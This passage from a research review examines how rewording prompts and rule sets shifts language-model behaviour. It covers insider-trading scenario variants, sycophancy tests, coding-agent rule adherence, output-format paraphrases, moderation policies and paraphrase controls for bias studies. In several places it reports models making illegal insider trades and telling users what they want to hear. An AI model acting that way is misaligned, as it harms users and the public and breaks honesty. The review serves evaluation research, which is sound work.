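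Chance can't explain these differences either. With 300 trials, the standard error of a rate near 80% is a little over two points. The researchers also ran the unchanged scenario six times to measure *run-to-run noise*, the variation between runs of identical text, and found far less variation than between versions. The published scenario produced more insider trading than the average of its variations, possibly because models had seen it or descriptions of it in training. A developer's original rule set could be just as untypical of its rewordings, which matters for any experiment that starts from an existing text.

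A five-day project in mid-2026 looked for the same effect in tests of honesty, attempts at persuasion, and sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear). It covered 14 models and 26 kinds of variation, from typos to changes in tone. The team ran each original prompt 20 times and each variation four times to compare the effect of a variation with run-to-run noise. In the sycophancy tests, nearly all the models' behaviour changed more across variations than across repeated runs of the same prompt. The difference was less clear for honesty and persuasion. Overall, the team found neither of the patterns it had expected, which were that deeper changes would have larger effects and that more capable models would be steadier.

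These results are more inconclusive than negative. The honesty and persuasion tests used only two original prompts each, so each variation had eight responses per model. If a model behaves badly about half the time, a rate based on eight responses has a standard error of roughly 18 percentage points, enough to hide all but very large effects. The one consistent finding was that presenting a request as hypothetical increased sycophancy, mainly in less capable models. That edit changes the request's meaning, so it would not count as a paraphrase here.

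Two tests with careful paraphrases found much smaller effects. *Do Language Models Share Your Doctor's Priorities?* (2026) gave three frontier models clinical cases in which ethical values conflict, then reworded the phrase for one value and left the rest unchanged. Paraphrase changed the model's usual decision in fewer than 9% of trials, compared with 3% when the text stayed the same. The difference was not statistically significant, but the test does not rule out a modest effect, and a rise from 3% to nearly 9% would nearly triple the rate.

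*When Protection Overrides Consequences* (2026) asked four models which of two situations they would deal with first, such as a watercolor painting or a dog left out in the rain. Two judges had to accept each paraphrase before it was used. Across 262 prompts, paraphrasing did not reliably change the average rate at which the models put the living creature first. The average would also stay the same if half the paraphrases raised the rate by ten points and the other half lowered it by ten, but a null band would have to be wide enough to include both changes.

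### How much of the sensitivity comes from scoring

If a scoring method only recognizes answers in a particular form, a score can change with the prompt even when the model's answers are equally good. Hua, Tang and colleagues (2025), in *Flaw or Artifact?*, argue that this explains much of the sensitivity found in earlier studies. They ran seven models with twelve prompt templates on six tests, and scored most of the tests in two ways. The conventional method for multiple-choice questions calculates the probability the model assigns to each option and takes the most probable one as its answer. In the alternative, the model replies freely and a language model judges whether the reply matches the correct answer.

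On ARC-Challenge, a set of school science questions, the accuracy of Google's Gemma-2 had a standard deviation of 28 points across templates under the conventional method and half a point with the judge. The average rank correlation between templates for four open models also rose from 0.30 to 0.92, where 1 means the models are ranked in the same order every time. Human annotators largely agreed with the judge. On a mathematics test, where the conventional method already recognized equivalent ways of writing an answer, both methods gave similarly stable results.

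The main FormatSpread results also rely on option probabilities, so the objection applies to them. Sclar and colleagues' own results give it some support. On the stereotype task, the layout with colons scored 4.3% against 82.6% for the other layout under the probability method, but 61.2% against 33.2% when they checked how the model's written answer began. Hua and colleagues tested newer models and did not rescore LLaMA-2, so their results don't show how much of the original 7.5-point median would remain.

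Some real instability remains under a better scoring method. The annotators gave the same verdict under all twelve templates for 73% of questions overall, but for only 52% on GPQA Diamond, a set of hard science questions. For the other questions, at least one template changed whether the answer was right. The average stays steady because gains on some questions offset losses on others. An adherence rate could likewise stay steady across rewordings while the model's conduct in particular cases changes.

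Habib, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *TEXT2NGAC*, show how an artifact and a real effect can combine. Their system translates written access policies, such as rules on who may edit a patient's record, into a formal model that a computer can enforce. They had a language model paraphrase 40 sentences from each of three policy documents and discarded the few paraphrases that failed a check on meaning. They compared how accurately a single model translated the originals and the paraphrases.

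| Policy document | Drop under exact matching | Drop when equivalent answers count |
|---|---|---|
| Health records (iTrust) | 50.0 | 19.4 |
| Conference management (CyberChair) | 42.1 | 18.4 |
| University course registration (IBM) | 36.1 | 13.9 |

Exact matching compares each translation with an answer key based on the original sentence. If a paraphrase says "submit" where the original said "send", the model copies the new verb and loses the point. Habib and colleagues attribute roughly half of the drop to scoring, although the share is 56% to 61% by their own figures. The remaining drops are still large, but they may be partly due to the set-up, since the worked examples in the prompt followed the original phrasing. The full system with several models dropped by 7.9 points on one document, which could be chance because the confidence interval runs from a loss of 21 points to a gain of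 5.

This objection applies less to tests of conduct that score an action. In the insider-trading scenario, whether a trade is illegal does not depend on what the model writes about it, so rigid answer matching is unlikely to explain the 88.7-point difference.

### Whether newer models are less sensitive

*Brittlebench* (Romanou, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2026), a study by researchers mainly at Meta, provides the best evidence on newer models. The researchers altered the questions in six multiple-choice tests in four ways: word-level changes, including typos and odd spacing; padding with stray characters, such as quotation marks, at the start and end; added context, including emotional phrases and persona descriptions; and paraphrases written by GPT-4o. The table shows the largest loss of accuracy within each group of changes, in percentage points and averaged over the six tests.

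| Model | Word-level changes | Padding | Added context | Paraphrase |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 6.49 | 1.87 | 1.56 | 0.38 |
| GPT-5 (minimal thinking) | 9.32 | 0.77 | 4.75 | 5.66 |
| Qwen3-32B | 7.54 | 5.41 | 0.83 | 0.49 |
| Qwen3-8B | 8.50 | 16.47 | 0.95 | 0.60 |
| Qwen3-4B | 9.27 | 7.17 | 0.79 | 1.18 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 7.49 | 6.65 | 1.88 | 0.88 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 7.08 | 10.51 | 5.31 | −0.01 |
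| Llama 3.1 8B | 9.42 | 21.61 | 14.78 | 0.00 |

Paraphrasing lowered scores by about 1.2 points or less for every model except GPT-5, which lost 5.66 points, perhaps because the researchers ran it with little of its usual reasoning. The drop of zero for Llama 3.1 8B is slightly misleading, because its scores on the best and worst paraphrases differed by 3.23 points, with some paraphrases raising its score. Romanou and colleagues also suggest that a language model's paraphrases may make questions easier by standardising their language. Ten rewordings from one model could therefore vary less than ten from different people.

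Typos and spacing changes still lower even the frontier models' scores by six to nine points. Letting Claude Opus 4.5 reason step by step before answering raised its accuracy, but the average loss from the worst word-level changes fell only from 2.79 to 2.38 points.

Romanou and colleagues also split the variance in correct answers into two parts. If Y is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one, D is the question and P is the version of the prompt, then

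Var(Y) = Var_D(E_P[Y | D]) + E_D[Var_P(Y | D)]

The first part is large when some questions are consistently harder than others, and the second is large when the model gets the same question right in one version and wrong in another. The second part made up about half of the total for most of the open models and more than a quarter for the two commercial ones. These shares cover all four kinds of change, and they include any run-to-run noise because each version was run only once.

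Prompt wording can account for a large share of the variance in a model's answers even when its overall score is steady. Suppose a model answers each of 1,000 questions correctly under 80% of wordings, and its mistakes are independent across questions. All the variance then comes from the prompt, but the total score has a standard deviation of only about 1.3 percentage points. The insider-trading test had a single scenario, so the effects of wording could not average out across questions. This difference in design probably explains some of the contrast between its huge swings and the small effects in Brittlebench.

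Newer models seem less sensitive to the paraphrasing of clear questions than the LLaMA-2 generation, although the tests and scoring methods also changed. Model size is a weaker predictor of sensitivity. Sclar and colleagues found large spreads in LLaMA-2 models of every size. Kostić and colleagues found that substituting synonyms lowered larger models' scores less on SQuAD and AMEGA (correlations between size and score drop of −0.47 and −0.67) but more on MMLU (0.84). There is too little evidence on conduct to establish a trend.

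### Scores with no room to move

The MMLU correlation is partly an artifact of low starting scores. Guessing among four options gives 25%, and the smallest models scored 13.3% and 25.7% on the original questions. Their scores had little room to fall when the wording changed, so their small drops are weak evidence of robustness.

The same caution applies to the Claude and GPT models in the insider-trading scenario. If a model never trades on the tip, wording may have no effect on it, or the model may be so far from trading that even a strong effect doesn't show. Suppose a rewording multiplies the odds of a violation by 1.65. A model that violates the law in half of trials would rise to about 62%, and one that does so in 1% of trials would rise to 1.6%. Even zero violations in 300 trials is compatible with a true rate of up to about 1%. The five-day project had the same problem, since many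 of its scores were close to 0 or 1 before anyone changed the prompts.

One way to separate the two explanations is to make a change that should affect the result and check that it does. In the clinical cases, the researchers also reversed the ethical values at stake, and the models' decisions changed far more often than under paraphrase. *Do Language Models Share Your Doctor's Priorities?* offers better evidence of low sensitivity to paraphrase than uniform refusals would, because the same models could change their answers on the same kind of case. Another way is to choose harder test cases, where the original wording succeeds some of the time.

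The developer's rule set in the six-point example scores 78%, which leaves room for the score to rise or fall, but it would be as hard to move as a score of 100% if the model always passed the same 78% of cases and always failed the rest. Running each case several times under the original wording would show how many cases the model passes on some runs and fails on others.

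## How far wording alone moves adherence to rules

A few studies reword an instruction and measure how often a model follows it. This is closer to the proposed experiment than measuring exam accuracy or insider trading, which gives only indirect evidence about rules. Rewording changed adherence by anywhere from less than one percentage point to more than fifty.

### One coding rule in four styles

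The clearest test is *Do Coding Agents Follow AGENTS.md?*, which compares four versions of one rule. It uses 86 programming tasks from projects that already had a file of instructions for AI assistants, and adds the rule as the last line of each file. The rule requires the assistant to put the comment "# @tracked" directly below the first line of every Python function it adds or changes. A program can check this, so the scores don't depend on a judge.

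The direct version of the rule starts with "Add the comment" and applies to "every Python function you add or modify". The explanatory version adds "because our code-audit system uses this marker to identify agent-touched functions". The conditional version starts with "If you add or modify a Python function", and the prohibitive one with "Never add or modify a Python function without the comment".

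The researchers ran every version three times on each task with four models. Each model worked inside a harness, the software that lets it read and edit files. The table shows the percentage of sessions in which every relevant function had the comment.

| Model (harness) | Direct | Explanatory | Conditional | Prohibitive |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 (Claude Code) | 78.0 | 77.2 | 64.2 | 70.7 |
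| Claude Sonnet 5 (Claude Code) | 71.6 | 49.4 | 35.6 | 17.3 |
| GPT-OSS-120B (qwen-code) | 6.7 | 20.4 | 0.8 | 0.4 |
| Qwen3-Coder-Next (qwen-code) | 1.3 | 0.8 | 0.4 | 0.0 |

Style made a statistically significant difference for the first three models. For Sonnet 5, all six pairs of styles differed significantly, and the best style scored 54 points higher than the worst. For Opus 5, only the conditional version differed significantly, scoring below the direct and explanatory ones.

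The best style also differed between models. Giving a reason made almost no difference to Opus 5, lowered Sonnet 5's compliance by 22 points, and tripled GPT-OSS-120B's. GPT-OSS-120B had followed the purchasing regulation in every trial whichever verb Okamoto and colleagues used, so a model's sensitivity to wording can vary from rule to rule.

The conditional version did worse than the direct one with every model. The researchers suggest that the rule is easier to overlook when a model must first judge whether the condition applies. The prohibitive version may be less clear as an instruction to add anything, because "A Python function without the comment" can also be read as a description of functions that the assistant should leave alone. Both readings still forbid changing a function without adding the comment, so the version counts as a rewording.

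The study uses only one text per style, so it can't separate the effect of conditional phrasing from the effect of this particular conditional sentence. It also tests only one trivial rule, and its 86 tasks come from just ten projects, so its significance tests somewhat overstate the evidence. Qwen3-Coder-Next's scores are too close to zero to show whether the model is robust to rewording.

The scoring probably enlarges the differences too, because a session fails if a single function lacks the comment. Suppose an assistant adds the comment to 95% of functions under one wording and 90% under another, and its omissions are independent. It would pass 60% of ten-function sessions under the first wording and 35% under the second, so a five-point difference per function becomes a 25-point difference per session.

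### Changing the file around the rule

The researchers borrowed the comment from an earlier experiment, which kept the sentence fixed and changed the file around it. McMillan (2026), in *Instruction Adherence in Coding Agent Configuration Files*, ran 1,650 sessions of Claude Code on two TypeScript projects, mostly with Claude Sonnet 4.6. McMillan tested each version of the file in 50 sessions, ten for each of five programming tasks in the main project, and scored each function separately. Without an instruction file, no model added the comment.

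The table gives the main results for Sonnet 4.6. The last column shows statistical power, the chance that the experiment would have detected a real difference of ten points.

| What changed | Versions | Functions with the comment (%) | Power |
|---|---|---|---|
| Length of the file | 25, 100, 250 and 500 lines | 60.0, 65.2, 67.7, 64.0 | 70% |
| Position of the rule | Five positions from top to bottom | 67.7, 63.2, 64.0, 64.0, 61.8 | 99% |
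| Number of files | One, two and four | 67.7, 68.2, 61.7 | 82% |
| Contradictory rule in a second file | Absent, present | 63.7, 64.1 | 99% |

None of these differences was statistically significant, but the evidence for no effect is stronger for some than for others. McMillan calculated Bayes factors, which compare how well the data fit an effect and no effect. They favour no effect by about 10 to 1 for file length and 19 to 1 for the contradictory rule. For length, McMillan tested for a steady rise or fall, so the result provides little evidence about whether medium-length files do best.

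The confidence intervals for position and number of files do not rule out effects larger than about six points, although McMillan argues that they do. The observed drop from the top position to the bottom was 5.9 points, and the interval extends about 5.9 points either way, so it runs from roughly zero to twelve. The same is true of the drop from one file to four. A six-point gap between two rule sets could therefore come from moving rules around.

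Of the four changes, only moving the rule is a rewording of the file. The others add material or, in the last case, a conflicting requirement. The second file prohibited comments of this kind inside functions, so it is surprising that compliance stayed at 64%. Perhaps the model treated the more specific rule as an exception. A change that looks drastic to a person can have less effect than switching from "add" to "if you add".

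The two studies don't contradict each other, because McMillan never varied the wording of the rule and warns that an equivalent sentence might have worked better or worse. Their rates also aren't directly comparable, since the AGENTS.md study's standard is no omissions. In McMillan's main experiment, about 63% of functions had the comment, but only 34% of sessions met that standard.

The task affected compliance much more than changes to the file did. Sonnet 4.6 marked 84.4% of functions when it built a button and 45.1% when it reorganised an existing sidebar. It also tended to comply less as it wrote more functions in a session, although McMillan noticed this only during the analysis and it varied by task. If two rule sets were tested on different tasks, their compliance rates could easily differ by more than any of these changes to the file would produce.

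### Paraphrasing an output format

Neither coding study reports how much the score changes when the same text is tested again. *Probing Instruction Execution Stability of Large Language Models under Semantic Paraphrase* (Maiti and Chowdhury, 2026) includes this control by running a base prompt and three paraphrases three times each. Eight open models sorted 4,000 short news items into four categories and returned each answer in JSON, a standard data format. The answer had to contain the category, a supporting quotation of five to ten words, and a list of three shorter phrases from the text.

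The table shows the percentage of answers that met the requirements for these three fields. The last column gives the percentage of news items for which all three runs of the base prompt had the same result, valid or invalid.

| Model | Base | Paraphrase 1 | Paraphrase 2 | Paraphrase 3 | Same result in all base runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B | 51.0 | 8.8 | 15.2 | 44.7 | 80.5 |
| Mistral-7B | 43.2 | 43.5 | 42.4 | 40.8 | 87.1 |
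| Qwen2.5-7B | 50.3 | 0.7 | 58.0 | 8.1 | 91.4 |
| Falcon3-7B | 34.8 | 46.8 | 41.4 | 43.4 | 85.7 |
| Hermes-3-8B | 40.5 | 40.2 | 44.9 | 46.5 | 87.3 |
| Olmo-3-7B | 11.7 | 7.8 | 15.9 | 0.8 | 94.5 |
| Granite-3.3-8B | 26.8 | 34.6 | 23.2 | 12.0 | 87.1 |
| LFM2-8B | 26.0 | 12.1 | 18.4 | 9.0 | 87.3 |

Run-to-run noise is small by comparison. If a model gives a valid answer for some item with probability p, three independent runs disagree with probability 3p(1 − p). Llama's runs disagreed on 19.5% of items, so p(1 − p) averages 0.195 / 3 = 0.065. Over 12,000 answers, the standard error of the overall rate is √(0.065 / 12,000), or about 0.2 percentage points. The other models' runs disagreed less often. Even Mistral's range of 2.7 points is too large to be run-to-run noise, and Llama's is 42 points.

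But paraphrases 1 and 3 ask only for three distinct phrases, while the base prompt and paraphrase 2 say that the phrases must form a "list". Qwen did well under the two versions that include the word and far worse under the two that omit it. In Maiti and Chowdhury's example of a failure, Qwen wrote the three phrases one after another without the brackets that mark a list. That answer isn't valid JSON, so it breaks all four versions of the instructions, but the missing word probably caused the mistake.

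So only paraphrase 2 is strictly a rewording of the base prompt. Between those two texts, adherence changed by less than eight points for seven of the eight models. Llama's adherence still fell from 51.0% to 15.2%, which the missing word can't explain. Including the two faulty paraphrases would also widen the null band. Qwen's range is 57 points across all four texts but under eight across the two equivalent ones.

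The scores also omit violations of one rule, which Maiti and Chowdhury recorded separately. All four prompts prohibited any text outside the JSON, but no model complied in more than about 15% of its answers under any wording. Maiti and Chowdhury also checked whether the models still chose the same category after a paraphrase. For every model except Olmo, agreement was above 90% in nearly every comparison. The paraphrases mainly disrupted the format of the answers and had little effect on how the models classified the news.

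### Rewording a moderation policy

Formatting rules are easy to check but rarely involve much judgment. *Safety-Flag* (Hu, 2026) tested how well language models decide whether content is unsafe, and reworded the instructions as a side experiment. Four models judged about 200 items from each of three existing datasets, roughly half harmful and half benign. The score consists of the false-alarm rate (the share of benign items a model flags) and the miss rate (the share of harmful items it lets through).

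XSTest contains harmless requests that sound dangerous, along with harmful counterparts. One paraphrase cut Llama-3.1-8B's false-alarm rate on XSTest from 97% to 49%. Its miss rate rose only from 0% to 1%, so its share of correct verdicts rose from about 52% to 75%. The same paraphrase barely helped Llama on moral judgments from the Ethics dataset, where it still flagged 93% of acceptable actions. OLMo-2-7B, by contrast, changed more on Ethics than on the other two datasets, with its miss rate falling from 80% to 50%. Qwen2.5-7B's and Gemma-2-9B's false-alarm and miss rates changed by at most five percentage points.

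With about 100 benign items per dataset, chance could easily produce a five-point change but not a 48-point one. Hu does not print the paraphrase and describes it only as a rewording that keeps the order of the answers. We therefore can't rule out that it also made the policy less strict, which would explain why Llama raised fewer false alarms. The correct verdicts come from the original datasets, so the results measure agreement with those labels and only indirectly measure adherence to the policy as written.

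Hu's other edit swaps the letters the models answer with, originally (A) to flag an item and (B) to let it pass, and leaves the policy's wording unchanged. On Ethics, OLMo went from missing 80% of the immoral actions to missing 2%, but it also began to flag 73% of the acceptable ones. Its share of correct verdicts rose by only about four points. An adherence rate can therefore change little while a model switches from one kind of violation to the opposite kind.

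### Tests with many different instructions

All the experiments so far reword one rule or one short set of instructions. IFEval, a widely used test of instruction-following, has 541 prompts with requirements that a program can check, such as a minimum number of words. Researchers have reworded the prompts in several ways, and the average scores hardly changed.

*Enhancing Instruction Following of LLMs via Activation Steering with Dynamic Rejection* (2026) tested prompts rewritten to put the requirements in a separate bulleted list. All three reported scores fell by less than a point, for example from 74.4 to 73.5. *RAIN-Merging* (2026) used GPT-4o to write three paraphrases of each of 200 IFEval prompts. The merged model's accuracy on the paraphrases was 1.01 times its accuracy on the originals. This ratio was lower for the two models merged to make it.

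In *Revisiting the Reliability of Language Models in Instruction-Following*, Dong, Zhang and colleagues (2025) report much larger effects with a stricter measure. They built ten related prompts for each IFEval case and counted a success only if the model passed all ten. GPT-5 scored 95.9% on the original prompts and about 78% on the stricter measure, a relative drop of 18.3%. For GPT-3.5 Turbo the drop was 54.7%.

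These drops overstate the effect of wording. Some of the related prompts paraphrase the original, but others add a requirement or change one, for instance from "at least 400 words" to "around 450 words". Ordinary inconsistency also lowers the score. A model with an independent 95.9% chance of passing each prompt would pass all ten only 66% of the time, even if wording had no effect. GPT-5 did better than that, presumably because it tends to fail the same cases repeatedly. To isolate the effect of wording, Dong and colleagues would have to compare ten paraphrases with ten runs of the same prompt.

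As with exam questions, the averages in the other two tests may have stayed steady because gains on some instructions cancelled out losses on others. For the same reason, rewording should shift average adherence less for a large set of rules than for a single rule. If rewording one rule shifts adherence with a standard deviation of 10 points, and the shifts are independent across 20 rules with equal numbers of test cases, the standard deviation for the whole set is 10/√20, or about 2.2 points.

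But the shifts may not be independent. An author who likes conditional sentences will probably use them throughout, and if a model follows conditional rules less often, the losses add up instead of cancelling. The null band for a long document therefore depends on whether its rewordings vary in style from rule to rule or keep one style.

### Rewording a whole constitution

Che and Wu (2026), in *Constitutional Value Potentials*, prepared almost exactly the materials the proposed experiment needs. They wrote a 26-clause constitution about ten values, such as honesty and privacy, including rules for when values conflict. Each clause has three wordings, and the clauses appear in five orders. They also wrote five paraphrases of the single-sentence instructions they used in a simpler version of the test. In both versions, a language model judged which value each response favoured.

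Che and Wu were trying to predict these outcomes from the models' internal activity, so they combined the responses to different wordings and report no adherence rate for any single wording. Their analysis tracks which paraphrase produced each response, and three Qwen models alone gave more than 126,000 judged responses, so the data may be enough to calculate how much adherence varies with wording. Che and Wu also reversed the priority between the two values, which changes what the constitution requires, so the calculation would have to separate that effect from the effect of wording.

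### Observed ranges

The table lists the effects on adherence for individual models. For the moderation policy, adherence is the approximate share of correct verdicts, calculated from the two error rates. The last column shows whether each edit meets the definition of a rewording.

| Rule | Model | Edit | Adherence (%) | Range (points) | True rewording? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Comment in Python code | Claude Sonnet 5 | Direct, conditional or prohibitive style | 17.3–71.6 | 54.3 | Yes |
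| Comment in Python code | Claude Opus 5 | Direct, conditional or prohibitive style | 64.2–78.0 | 13.8 | Yes |
| Comment in Python code | GPT-OSS-120B | Direct, conditional or prohibitive style | 0.4–6.7 | 6.3 | Yes |
| Comment in Python code | Qwen3-Coder-Next | Direct, conditional or prohibitive style | 0.0–1.3 | 1.3 | Yes |
| Comment in Python code | Claude Sonnet 5 | Adding a reason | 49.4–71.6 | 22.2 | Debatable, though the reason requires nothing new |
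| Comment in Python code | GPT-OSS-120B | Adding a reason | 6.7–20.4 | 13.7 | Debatable, though the reason requires nothing new |
| Comment in TypeScript code | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Moving the rule within the file | 61.8–67.7 | 5.9 | Yes |
| Comment in TypeScript code | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Changing the length of the file | 60.0–67.7 | 7.7 | No, adds other material |
| Comment in TypeScript code | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Adding a contradictory rule | 63.7–64.1 | 0.3 | No |
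| JSON format | Llama-3-8B | Paraphrase 2 | 15.2–51.0 | 35.8 | Yes |
| JSON format | Qwen2.5-7B | Paraphrase 2 | 50.3–58.0 | 7.7 | Yes |
| JSON format | Mistral-7B | Paraphrase 2 | 42.4–43.2 | 0.8 | Yes |
| JSON format | Qwen2.5-7B | All three paraphrases | 0.7–58.0 | 57.3 | No, two omit "list" |
| Moderation policy (XSTest) | Llama-3.1-8B | Paraphrase | 52–75 | 24 | Unconfirmed |
| Moderation policy (Ethics) | OLMo-2-7B | Paraphrase | 59–72 | 13 | Unconfirmed |
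| Moderation policy (XSTest) | Llama-3.1-8B | Swapping the answer letters | 52–82 | 30 | Yes |

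## Using paraphrases as a control condition

Researchers who test AI systems for bias face the same problem as anyone comparing two rule sets, and they have a more developed way of handling it. They usually use *counterfactual prompting*, which means changing one fact in a prompt, such as a patient's gender, and counting how often the model's answer changes. In *Compared to What?*, Yang, Levy and colleagues (2026) did this with 919 multiple-choice questions about diagnosis, leaving out any where gender is medically relevant. Swapping all the gendered words changed 14.9% of the answers of a small DeepSeek-R1 model. Rewording one random sentence in each question, without changing the gender, changed 14.1%. The difference was not statistically significant, so the 14.9% figure is not by itself evidence of gender bias.

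A larger model was steadier, changing 7.4% of its answers after a gender swap and 6.0% after a paraphrase. The difference was significant, so some of the effect seems to come from gender, but paraphrasing alone changed about four-fifths as many answers as the swap did.

### Treatments that come in several versions

The reasoning behind the comparison comes from epidemiology. VanderWeele and Hernan (2011), in *Causal inference under multiple versions of treatment*, give the example of a study that compares surgery with radiation for cancer. Some surgeons are better than others, so "surgery" has several versions, and its effect on a patient depends on who operates. If Y(a, k) is the outcome when a patient receives treatment a in version k, *treatment variation irrelevance* is the assumption that

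Y(a, k) = Y(a, k′) for any two versions k and k′ of the same treatment.

In plain words, it makes no difference to the outcome how the treatment is delivered.

Edits to a prompt break this assumption. A researcher can make a patient female by changing one word, changing every pronoun or choosing a new name, and a model may respond differently to each version. Each version also changes the prompt's vocabulary and grammar along with the patient's gender, so Yang and colleagues call any such edit a *compound treatment*. Feldman, Venugopal and colleagues (2026), in *Causal Effect Estimation with Latent Textual Treatments*, target a single feature of a text by adjusting a language model's internal activity as it writes, but warn that even this is rarely "surgical" because related features tend to change too.

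In a comparison of rule sets, the authorship process is the treatment, and the document it produces is one version of that treatment. This treatment is far more compound than a gender swap. The same staff, citizens and AI system could have written many different documents, and a model might follow some of them better than others.

Yang and colleagues take three remedies from the epidemiological literature. Researchers can define the treatment so narrowly that its versions no longer differ, for instance by studying only operations by one surgeon. They can also try many versions and show that the effect is stable, or estimate an average effect across versions. VanderWeele and Hernan point out that the average matters most to a patient who can't choose the surgeon. It also matters most to a company deciding whether to involve the public, because the company can't know in advance which document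 the participants will write.

Yang and colleagues use a form of the averaging approach and check whether the intended edit has a larger effect than harmless rewording. They say the result applies only to the wordings they tested, not to gender in general.

### Building the control

To measure the size of the targeted edit, a program counts how many tokens someone would have to insert, delete or replace to turn the original prompt into the edited one, and divides this by the number of tokens in the original. GPT-5.2 then paraphrases the original while trying to change the same share of tokens. It has up to 50 attempts to come within half a percentage point of that share. If it never does, the researchers keep the closest attempt that does not exceed the target.

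One prompt in the study is a 58-token message from a woman whose arms sometimes hurt when she sneezes. Changing her gender alters one token, and so does the matching paraphrase, which replaces "somewhat intense ache" with "fairly intense ache".

Matching the size of the edits matters because larger paraphrases change more answers. When Yang and colleagues raised the share of reworded tokens from 5% to 60%, the share of changed answers rose from 6% to 14% on one medical question and from 5% to 13% on another. A heavy paraphrase could hide the effect of a one-word edit, and a light one could make a long edit look more influential than it is.

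As a simpler control, the researchers also began the prompt with a fixed, irrelevant sentence: "A family member came with me to the appointment." Adding this sentence takes almost no work and can't easily distort the rest of the text, but the change is not the same size as the targeted edit.

A weaker control is to run the same prompt again, which measures run-to-run noise but not the effect of wording. *EQUITRIAGE* (2026), a study of gender bias in emergency triage, estimates its noise floor by running the same 500 cases twice.

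With a paraphrase for every prompt, the researchers can calculate a paired difference. If pᵢ is an original prompt, pᵢ′ its targeted edit, pᵢ″ its paraphrase, and d a measure of how far the model's answer moved, then

Δᵢ = d(pᵢ, pᵢ′) − d(pᵢ, pᵢ″).

A one-sided t-test then checks whether the average Δᵢ is above zero. Pairing helps because some cases are so finely balanced that almost any edit changes the answer. These cases raise both terms of Δᵢ, so much of their instability cancels out.

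### Flips, divergence and direction

The simplest choice for d is whether the answer changed, and its average is the *flip rate*. This measure loses a lot of information. If an edit lowers the probability of "yes" from 95% to 85%, the model's most likely answer is still "yes", so the flip rate stays at zero.

*Jensen-Shannon divergence* (JSD) compares the probabilities themselves. If P and Q are the model's probabilities for each answer before and after the edit, and M is the average of the two, then

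JSD = ½ Σ P(k) log₂[P(k)/M(k)] + ½ Σ Q(k) log₂[Q(k)/M(k)],

where k runs over the possible answers. JSD is 0 when the probabilities are the same and 1 when P and Q have no answer in common. For the drop from 95% to 85% it is about 0.02, which is small but not zero. In simulations by Yang and colleagues, JSD reliably detected moderate effects, while flip rate hardly did better than chance. The gap was widest where a model gave nearly every case the same answer.

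Neither measure has a sign. A shift toward "yes" and an equal shift toward "no" both count as change, so a model that moves at random can score as high as one that always moves the same way. For questions about direction, Yang and colleagues use a regression:

yᵢ′ − yᵢ″ = β dᵢ + εᵢ.

Here y is the model's preference for one answer over the other, measured after the targeted edit (yᵢ′) and after the paraphrase (yᵢ″). dᵢ is +1 if the edit made the person female and −1 if it made the person male, and εᵢ is the remaining variation. Random shifts tend to cancel out, so β estimates only the systematic effect of gender.

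Signed and unsigned measures can give very different results for neutral edits. *Is This Your Final Answer?* (2026) added irrelevant context to statistics questions. For each question, it compared 30 answers given with the context to 30 given without it. The change in the number of correct answers centred near zero for all 26 models. An unsigned measure would have been above zero for every model whose score changed on at least one question.

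### Results on medical triage

Yang and colleagues used their method to recheck *The MedPerturb Dataset* (2025), in which Abinitha Gourabathina and colleagues concluded that gender and writing style influenced language models' treatment decisions more than clinicians'. The recheck used 100 patient descriptions and three yes-or-no questions: whether the patient could manage at home, should visit a clinic, and needed resources such as lab tests. The four edits were swapping the patient's gender, removing it, adding uncertain phrases such as "I think", and adding colorful language such as "really" and exclamation marks.

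Two Llama 3.1 models answered the questions, and the researchers scored each combination with five measures: flip rate, JSD, a close relative of JSD, and two measures of agreement between sets of answers. That made 120 tests against the matched paraphrases. To limit false alarms across so many tests, the researchers required a p-value below about 0.004. Only five tests met this threshold, all for colorful language on the smaller model and none for the gender edits. On the question about managing at home, colorful language changed that model's answer 17 percentage points more often than paraphrase did.

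The researchers also compared each edit with repeated runs of the unchanged prompt. The table shows how many of the six combinations of question and model had a significant effect. In the last column, a combination counts if any of the five measures was significant.

| Edit | Share of tokens changed | Significant against repeated runs | Significant against paraphrase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Swapping gender | Mostly under 5% | 2 of 6 | 0 of 6 |
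| Removing gender | Mostly under 5% | 0 of 6 | 0 of 6 |
| Uncertain language | 57% (median) | 6 of 6 | 0 of 6 |
| Colorful language | 53% (median) | 6 of 6 | 2 of 6 |

Of the 24 combinations, 14 exceeded run-to-run noise, but 12 of those 14 failed the comparison with paraphrases. A researcher who only reran the developer's rule set could similarly credit authorship with an effect that any rewording might have. The drop from 14 to two probably overstates this risk, though. Yang and colleagues note that the two tests used different statistics, and that it is harder to show that an edit has more effect than a paraphrase than to show that it has any effect. They don't estimate how much of the drop this explains.

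The size of the control also changed the results. Colorful language changed answers about managing at home more often than the fixed sentence did, by 26 percentage points for the smaller model and 10 for the larger one. When the control was matched paraphrases, the difference was 17 points for the smaller model and 2 for the larger one.

Matching worked well for gender edits but often failed for edits that changed more than 20% of the tokens. Only 43 of those 196 edits got a paraphrase within the tolerance. The other paraphrases changed too little, by 27 points on average. This makes the negative result for uncertain language more convincing, since its effect did not exceed even that of an easier control. The positive result for colorful language is slightly weaker for the same reason, although half of its paraphrases reached at least 97% of their targets.

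Two checks suggest the method is neither too strict nor too lenient. As a positive control, Yang and colleagues swapped the patient's gender and asked "Is this patient male?" The swap changed 87% of the smaller model's answers and 96% of the larger one's, far more than paraphrase did. As a negative control, they kept the question but made the patient one year older. The effect on the smaller model was not significant on four of the five measures and was borderline on the fifth (p = 0.046).

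With only 100 patients, the study could have missed a modest effect of gender. Yang and colleagues also warn that some paraphrases may have changed the medical meaning, for instance by making a patient sound less reliable. Such changes would enlarge the effect of paraphrase and make a real effect of gender harder to detect, just as loose rewordings of a rule set widen the null band. They therefore treat a negative result as a failure to distinguish the edit from paraphrase, not as proof that the edit has no effect.

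### Finding a small effect in one direction

The regression did find bias in a test with more data and a clear expected direction. Yang and colleagues gave two Qwen3 models 4,472 short biographies from the Bias-in-Bios dataset and asked whether each person was a professor or a nurse. Making the person female lowered the log-odds of "professor" by about 0.5 in both models, which would reduce a 50% probability of "professor" to about 38%.

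The models were usually too confident for a half-unit shift to change the answer, and the larger model's flip rate was only 0.7 points higher than under paraphrase. On a separate set of 1,724 biographies, the smaller model's flip rate was no longer significantly higher than under paraphrase, but the effect was still easy to detect with the regression.

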